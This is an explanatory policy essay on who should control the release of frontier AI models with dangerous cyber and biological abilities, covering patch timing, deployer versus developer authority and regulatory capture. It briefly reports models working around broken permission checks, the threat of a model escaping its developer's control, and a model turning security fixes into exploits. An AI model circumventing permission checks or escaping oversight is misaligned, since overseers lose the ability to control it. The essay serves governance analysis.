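Take a software flaw that, for now, only a restricted model can find. Defenders find it on the first day of the restriction, and the software's maker publishes a fix 90 days later, a deadline that security researchers often set. After that, half of the machines still exposed install the fix every h days. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives on day L, the share of machines still exposed is

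2^(−(L − 90)/h)

The table compares software that updates itself, with an assumed h of 15 days, and hospital equipment, with an assumed h of 180 days.

| Lag before an open model arrives | Self-updating software still exposed | Hospital equipment still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 100% | 100% |
| 150 days | 6% | 79% |
| 210 days | 0.4% | 63% |

In this example, the restriction protects no one if the lag is three months, but nearly everyone whose software updates itself if the lag is five months. Most of the hospital equipment is still exposed after seven months, so for its owners the restriction mainly postpones the harm. If the maker published the fix in seven days instead of 90, a three-month lag would leave only about 2% of the self-updating machines exposed. It would still leave 73% of the hospital equipment exposed, so hospitals need faster installation of fixes more than a longer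 restriction.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws and built an attack that could steal files and passwords from anyone who visited a malicious page. The attack succeeded against six recent releases. Once such a model is available, the days between publishing a fix and installing it become much more dangerous. Flaws that defenders repair before the model is available are less of a problem.

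For Mythos Preview, the useful window lasted about five months, from the announcement until GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic released Fable 5 after two months, but this didn't end the window because Fable 5 had filters. Fasano and colleagues report that the selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. That is a substantial head start, at least where users had installed the fixes before the weights came out.

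### What British officials saw in the autumn

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency published its findings on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). The attackers combined hacking tools originally designed for security testing with cheap open models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission.

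GLM-5.3's weights came out shortly before the rise began, which suggests a link. But the agency also said that none of the weaknesses was new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A gate on models like Mythos Preview would therefore have prevented few of these attacks.

The AI tools made familiar attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. This access effect can be large. A long attempt at attacking one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

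Resold access is easier to deal with than open models, because the developer can look for resellers and close their accounts.

According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued on 6 October that the lack of any serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release weakened the case for a ban. But a month is a short time, and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker ran privately. The NCSC's findings suggest that open models are more useful to ordinary criminals than Lambert's observation implied, but they don't show the catastrophic attacks that supporters of a ban fear.

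At the start of November, British officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software makers were finding. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the UK's cyber agency as saying that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. So defenders were using the new abilities too. Many attackers still got in through weaknesses that organisations could have fixed earlier.

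### Adapting before the capability spreads

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that permanently stopping a capability's spread would require increasingly intrusive controls as training gets cheaper, and that it would be better to use the buffer to prepare.

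*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) divides the preparation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For an attack on a water company, that could mean prosecuting other attackers as a deterrent, isolating the pumps from the internet, and keeping a way to run them by hand.

The second half of Anthropic's framework lists many such measures. The national cybersecurity agency would get enough money to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports as now, each within seven days. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to install patches at a set frequency, and small hospitals and water utilities would receive help from engineers. For biology, the framework proposes that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders and customers, and that governments monitor for new pathogens, stockpile respirators and invest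 in broad-spectrum antiviral drugs.

An agency could hire people to process reports within a five-month lag, but Anthropic says the most important investments, including stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, take years and cannot be set up in a crisis. They therefore have to begin before any model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic also admits that plans for withstanding a loss of control over AI are much less developed.

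Restriction can slow adaptation by keeping good tools from defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used Z.ai's earlier open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a criminal group can. David Chismon of the NCSC also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, since automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

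Hugging Face's example shows the value of a defensive tool that no company can withdraw, but Hugging Face has engineers who can run one. A small hospital gains more if its software suppliers get the best models early and their fixes are then installed automatically. Anthropic suggests that governments help developers vet large numbers of defenders, which would widen access without giving the model to everyone. This would answer much of the objection if the vetting were fast and included small organisations.

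On 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to put less of their equipment on the internet and to install patches within hours. Two models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, which contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a comparable model by about the middle of 2027.

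## Who should have the final say

Someone must have the authority to hold a model back, even for five months. *Who Can Say No?* sets a demanding standard for that authority. People have control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time to make a difference, and are held accountable if they fail to act. Few people outside the developers meet that standard today. Evaluators can only examine models and give warnings, and governments can regulate only within their own borders.

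"Final say" can refer to two decisions. One is whether a model with a dangerous ability should be available, and to whom. The other is whether a model already in use may take a particular action, such as paying an invoice. The best person to make one of these decisions may be a poor choice for the other.

### Four candidates

| | Developer | Independent evaluator | State | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
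| Knowledge of the model | Best | Good, if the developer gives access | Partial, though it may know of secret threats | Poor, if the model is closed |
| Knowledge of the use | Sees requests but little of their setting | Little | Little | Best |
| Incentives | Earns money from release | Wants clients to hire it again | Fears blame for a disaster, but may put trade or politics first | Wants to avoid accidents in its own work |
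| Accountability | To investors, courts and some disclosure laws | To clients and any accrediting body | To voters and courts | To customers, courts and its own regulators |
| Risk of abuse | Favouring its own products and partners | Passing an unsafe model to please a client | Punishing companies it dislikes | Using the model to harm other people |

The developer and the deployer each know part of what matters. The state and the evaluator have less first-hand knowledge, but neither loses sales when a model is withheld. Of the four, only the state can bind every developer in its territory, which also makes its mistakes more serious. In June 2026, the US government took two Anthropic models out of service under a standard it had not published.

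A deployer has less reason to protect strangers than its own customers, and some deployers are themselves dangerous. If whoever uses the model has the final say, then criminals have it as well as hospitals.

### Wang's case for the deployer

Wang compares only the developer and the deployer. Under "frontier-provider sovereignty", the developer has the final say because it understands the model best. Under "action-centered deployer sovereignty", the final say belongs to the deployer, the organisation that authorises an action and suffers if it goes wrong.

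The argument depends on distinguishing provider safety from provider sovereignty. Provider safety is what a developer does to limit a model's dangers, such as testing, filtering and holding back a release. Provider sovereignty would be a right to decide whether a customer's particular action goes ahead. A developer can be very good at safety without earning that right, because it can know how a model behaves without knowing whether a bank should make a particular payment. Wang calls the danger "authority without consequence", because the developer would decide and the customer would have to explain the result to a regulator or a court.

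Wang scores the two arrangements on six criteria:

| Criterion | What it asks | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does whoever decides bear the consequences? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can they tell apart actions that look alike but differ in their setting? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Do the controls still work across different companies' software? | Weak | Strong |
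| Evidentiary closure | Is there a record of what happened and who approved it? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can they see a model's dangers early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does the arrangement avoid giving a few companies more power? | Weak | Strong |

The scores are Wang's own qualitative judgements and are not based on measurements. Wang works for Ond Holdings, a Toronto company, and favours a design called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions (PCAA), which attaches a record of checks and approvals to each action an AI agent takes. Wang acknowledges that the paper is closer to PCAA's implementation than to most rival designs and that this could bias it. PCAA is designed to provide portability and record-keeping, so its strong scores on those two criteria are weak evidence in its favour.

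The deployer's "moderate" score for seeing a model's dangers also looks too high, because the paper accepts elsewhere that perhaps no deployer can reliably spot signs of biological or cyber misuse in time. But the scores for consequences and context are convincing for everyday business actions, regardless of who wrote them.

Wang also finds support in public rules. He classes the European Union as mixed, leaning upstream, because its law puts direct duties on the developers of general-purpose models but still requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human overseers, monitor use and keep logs. NIST's risk-management framework leans strongly downstream because organisations are expected to set controls according to their own needs, resources and tolerance for risk. Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents also leans downstream, since it makes the organisations that deploy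 agents accountable for them and calls for meaningful human control.

These documents support shared responsibility better than final authority for deployers. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and Singapore's is a practical guide for companies deploying agents. Both would focus on what those organisations should do regardless of who controlled releases. An IBM survey that Wang cites is more direct evidence of a problem, since two thirds of the technology chiefs it covered were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. That is a good argument for giving deployers more power over the actions of AI systems, but it doesn't help decide who should release a model.

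Wang concedes that strong developer authority is "not only defensible but often necessary" in deciding whether to release a model, scale it up or give it dangerous tools, so the paper is compatible with a release gate. However, it assigns these decisions to the "provider / upstream authority" without separating the developer from the state or an independent evaluator. Wang's own first criterion, which favours the deployer for a bank payment, suggests that they should be separate. If a model helps to start an epidemic, the public bears most of the consequences and the developer only a small part, so the criterion favours giving the decision on a dangerous release to a body that answers to the public.

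### Whether safety is a property of the model

Engineers usually judge safety in a particular setting. For example, they assess a self-driving car for certain roads, speed limits and weather (McDermid, Jia and Habli, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, 2025). Safety research on frontier models mostly concerns dangers that don't depend on a particular application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

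*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, argued that this second approach has limited effect. Its example is a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with the harmful content on the linked web page, which isn't shown to the model. Because the text can be harmless, a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

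The essay extends this argument to biology and disinformation. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask questions about general laboratory work, so a model that could never help them would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to place most defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, for example, work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

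They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful regardless of use. They also say that training models to refuse has some use. O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes at the system or the place of use, and that ruling out either across the board is unhelpful.

A model's safety depends on its users and surroundings, but some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting that includes the public. If a model can find unknown flaws in hospital software and exploit them without expert direction, somebody among millions of users will want to do that. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to give early warning of such abilities so that defenders can prepare. They argue that refusals and filters offer limited protection, but this doesn't imply that a developer should release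 a model whose abilities nobody can yet defend against.

A model that writes one email has very little information about the attack it may be part of, but an AI agent that takes over a network carries out every step, so its developer can monitor the whole sequence. But a security team testing its own network may take exactly the same steps as a criminal. The developer can tell them apart only by finding out who the customer is and whether they own the network, so some of the context has to come from outside the model.

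That context doesn't always justify the deployer's authority either. In the phishing example, the attacker is the one who knows what the email is for. Lack of context is a reason to let an honest deployer decide, but not a reason to trust one who is deliberately hiding the context.

### A client's file

Suppose a law firm uses an AI agent to prepare documents, and the agent proposes to send a client's file to an outside forensic company. Wang uses a similar case. Several facts determine whether this is routine work or a serious breach:

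- whether the firm has approved the forensic company
- whether the receiving account belongs to the company or to one of its employees
- whether the transfer link is public or restricted
- whether someone authorised this transfer for this client

The developer knows none of these. Blocking every transfer of confidential files would make the agent useless to law firms, but the developer would protect nobody by allowing them all. A government can pass a confidentiality law, but no agency could judge each file in time.

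The firm can do better by controlling the action. In PCAA, software first checks whether the agent may make this kind of transfer. It then opens a record, notes the assumptions behind the transfer, such as an approved recipient, and obtains any required approval. Afterwards it records what happened. The approval has to come before the file leaves, because a partner who learns about a mistake the next morning cannot undo it. *Who Can Say No?* calls for evidence that someone has used a stop or tested it under independent observation, and an evaluator could provide that here by checking that the agent waits for approval.

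The client may suffer more than the firm, so consequences and authority don't match perfectly even in this case. But the client can identify the firm and sue it, which gives the firm a strong reason to be careful.

The firm, as deployer, has the final say over the transfer, but it still depends on the developer's safety work. The firm's approval step is useless if the agent can work around it, and Anthropic has reported rare cases of a model working around broken permission checks. The developer should test for this before release, since most law firms can't.

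### A pathogen

Suppose a biotechnology company gives its staff a model that can help someone with basic scientific training make a dangerous virus. An honest company may not know the model can do this, and a dishonest employee who does know will describe each request as ordinary research. The company's approval is therefore weak protection, though its laboratory rules and supervision still help.

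Leaving the decision to deployers also makes the least careful one decisive. Imagine that 1,000 organisations each have an independent 0.1% chance of letting a dangerous user get the help they need. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If 1,000 law firms each sent one file with the same error rate, about one file would go to the wrong recipient. Society can cope with that, but an epidemic from one of the biotechnology companies could reach people who had never heard of the company.

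Narayanan and Kapoor are right that making a pathogen takes much more than information, and the randomised trial of novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models. But there are options between answering everything and refusing all biology. Anthropic filters sensitive subjects and can exempt vetted laboratories. The filters still block some legitimate work, as the essay predicted, by researchers who can't easily get an exemption.

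Companies that sell synthetic DNA provide a useful defence outside the model, because they can screen orders whichever model a customer has used. Relying on screening alone would be unwise, because an attacker needs to find only one careless supplier. Testing and release controls therefore matter much more for the pathogen than for the file.

The developer should not decide alone. The developer and an evaluator can find out what the model is able to do, but how much risk of an epidemic to accept in exchange for faster research is a political question. Neither a company nor the evaluator it hired has a mandate to answer that for everyone else.

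### Who would gain from the rules

Regulatory capture happens when companies get a regulator, or the rules, to serve their interests instead of the public's. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of it. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes the accusation that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, and so gets rid of startups and open-source competitors.

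Sacks compared a future AI agency to the DMV, the American driving licence office notorious for queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while Chinese companies, free of such rules, caught up. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while critics like Sacks think it is "too powerful to centralize". Sacks also called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

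Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it supports exempt companies with low revenue or spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. He also argued that AI tends to concentrate economic power even without regulation, because training and running the best models takes so much computing power. Open models only partly solve this concentration, since they need chips too.

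The text of Anthropic's June framework supports the reply as far as startups are concerned. Its revenue and spending tests would place the direct costs on Anthropic and its largest rivals and exempt a new company with ten employees.

Among the companies the framework covers, the burden would be heaviest for one that had just become large enough to compete. If compliance cost each company $20 million a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a company at the framework's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 4% of its revenue on it. Anthropic would spend about 0.03%, since its annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites.

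Open-weight developers above the threshold cannot recall a model or keep a filter on every copy. A rule against releasing dangerous weights would help companies that sell access through their own servers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. It may still be the right rule, but an agency should apply it only to weights that have failed a test for a specific danger, because a broader ban could eliminate cheap competitors without making anyone safer.

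A slowdown that applied to everyone would help whoever was ahead when it began. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. Karpf nevertheless wants stronger government control, which is almost the opposite of Sacks's conclusion. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison between independent monitors at Anthropic and bank supervisors, arguing that bank supervisors make a difference because the government can impose serious penalties.

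Kahn answers Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, even though large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurants are a poor model for an industry where training one leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Kahn's other example, car making, is a closer comparison. That industry is fairly concentrated, and Kahn argues that regulation is not the main cause.

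In September Sacks said that it was up to developers to make their technology safe, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported. His alternative would avoid a central regulator, but it would leave decisions about the most powerful models with about five companies. Anyone who thinks frontier AI is too powerful to centralise has reason to worry about that concentration too.

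The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to examine who pays, who is exempt and who gains, but a company's motive doesn't show whether its proposal is good. Opponents of regulation have interests too, because a developer can sell more if nobody can block its models.

### The leaked bill

The best evidence about Anthropic's interests came from a draft federal bill that it had been circulating among lawmakers, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

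Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue the order. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (a Republican) and Lori Trahan (a Democrat) introduced in July. Both bills require independent evaluators, but Anthropic's draft sets no standards for them and lets them certify themselves, so developers could choose the cheapest and least demanding audit. Under the draft, the Commerce Department also could not set such standards later or define what counts as a safe model. Hashim does prefer Anthropic's draft on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

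The court would have to decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Requiring a court order is a reasonable protection against political abuse, and Anthropic had learned in June how quickly an agency could act without one. Hashim thinks this experience explains much of the draft. The word "imminent" is harder to defend. A developer about to publish dangerous weights may create no imminent risk, because an attacker could take months to use them. If the court waited for a known attacker with a plan, the weights would already be public and could not be recalled. The June framework at least offered lawmakers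 a choice of limits on the government's power.

The draft doesn't fit Sacks's accusation very well, because he warned of strict rules that would crush competitors, while the safety advocates complained that this bill was too weak. It looks more like a company's attempt to protect itself and other large developers from the government. Khan had noticed a similar imbalance in OpenAI's plan, which described the override of state laws in far more detail than its thresholds, measurements or evaluators.

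After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the section overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Amodei's November essay, published about six weeks after the leak, called for a broader government power to slow development. Lawmakers should still judge Anthropic by the text it gives them, because a court would apply that text, not the essay.

### The statement against Anthropic

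On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market flotation, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and a broad group of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power. The Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

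The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. The leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop frontier development, also signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, known for wanting AI to advance faster, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, whose business benefits from open models. They are unlikely to agree on who should control releases, and the statement doesn't propose an answer.

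The statement is right that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but "quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced and explained the change. The leaked bill gives some support to the charge about lobbying. The statement presents no test results or comparison with other developers, so it cannot show that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than theirs. It is more persuasive as an objection to letting any one developer decide for everyone. Amodei has made a similar point, warning that companies such as the East India Company once became powerful enough to act like states.

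### Dividing the authority

Wang proposes upstream authority over dangerous abilities, deployer authority over particular actions, and dual control where both kinds of risk are serious. With the upstream part divided among the developer, the evaluator and the state, the arrangement would look like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model with a dangerous ability | The developer may always hold it back; the state may block it under published rules | An independent evaluator tests it, and a court can review the state's order |
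| Which customers get a dangerous ability | The developer, using published criteria | The state hears appeals from customers it refuses |
| Whether an agent may take a particular action | The deployer | Auditors, the deployer's own regulators and the courts |
| Whether a dangerous ability may be used in a particular action | The developer and the deployer must both agree | An evaluator tests that either one can stop it |

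Dual control works well until the developer and the customer disagree in an emergency. Suppose a water company is under attack and wants a restricted model to probe its own pumps for the flaw the attackers are using. The company knows it owns the network, but the developer sees a customer asking how to break into a water system. If both must agree, a filter that blocks the request could leave the company defenceless for hours. Vetting the company in advance would solve most of this problem if the developer also had staff who could answer an urgent appeal at night.

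The boundary is also less clear when an attacker splits a job among several deployers. Each deployer sees a request that looks innocent, and only the developer can see how the requests fit together. The developer then needs the power to interrupt actions that every deployer has approved. That power should be narrow, because a pattern that looks like an attack could also be several hospitals responding to the same outbreak.

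A deployer that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it becomes partly a developer. It may be the only organisation that knows what the modified model can do, and the original developer can't switch that copy off. If the changes add a dangerous ability, the testing duties should pass to the deployer, though the state would first have to learn that the modified model exists.

When a developer uses an unreleased model in its own research, it is also the deployer. Dual control would then leave both decisions with the same company, so someone outside the company has to make the second one.

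A deployer can refuse any action its model proposes, but it cannot stop the developer or the state from withdrawing the model. A withdrawal interrupts every deployer's work, including work that was safe. A hospital that relies on a model for prescriptions needs either advance notice or a second system that its staff have already practised using.
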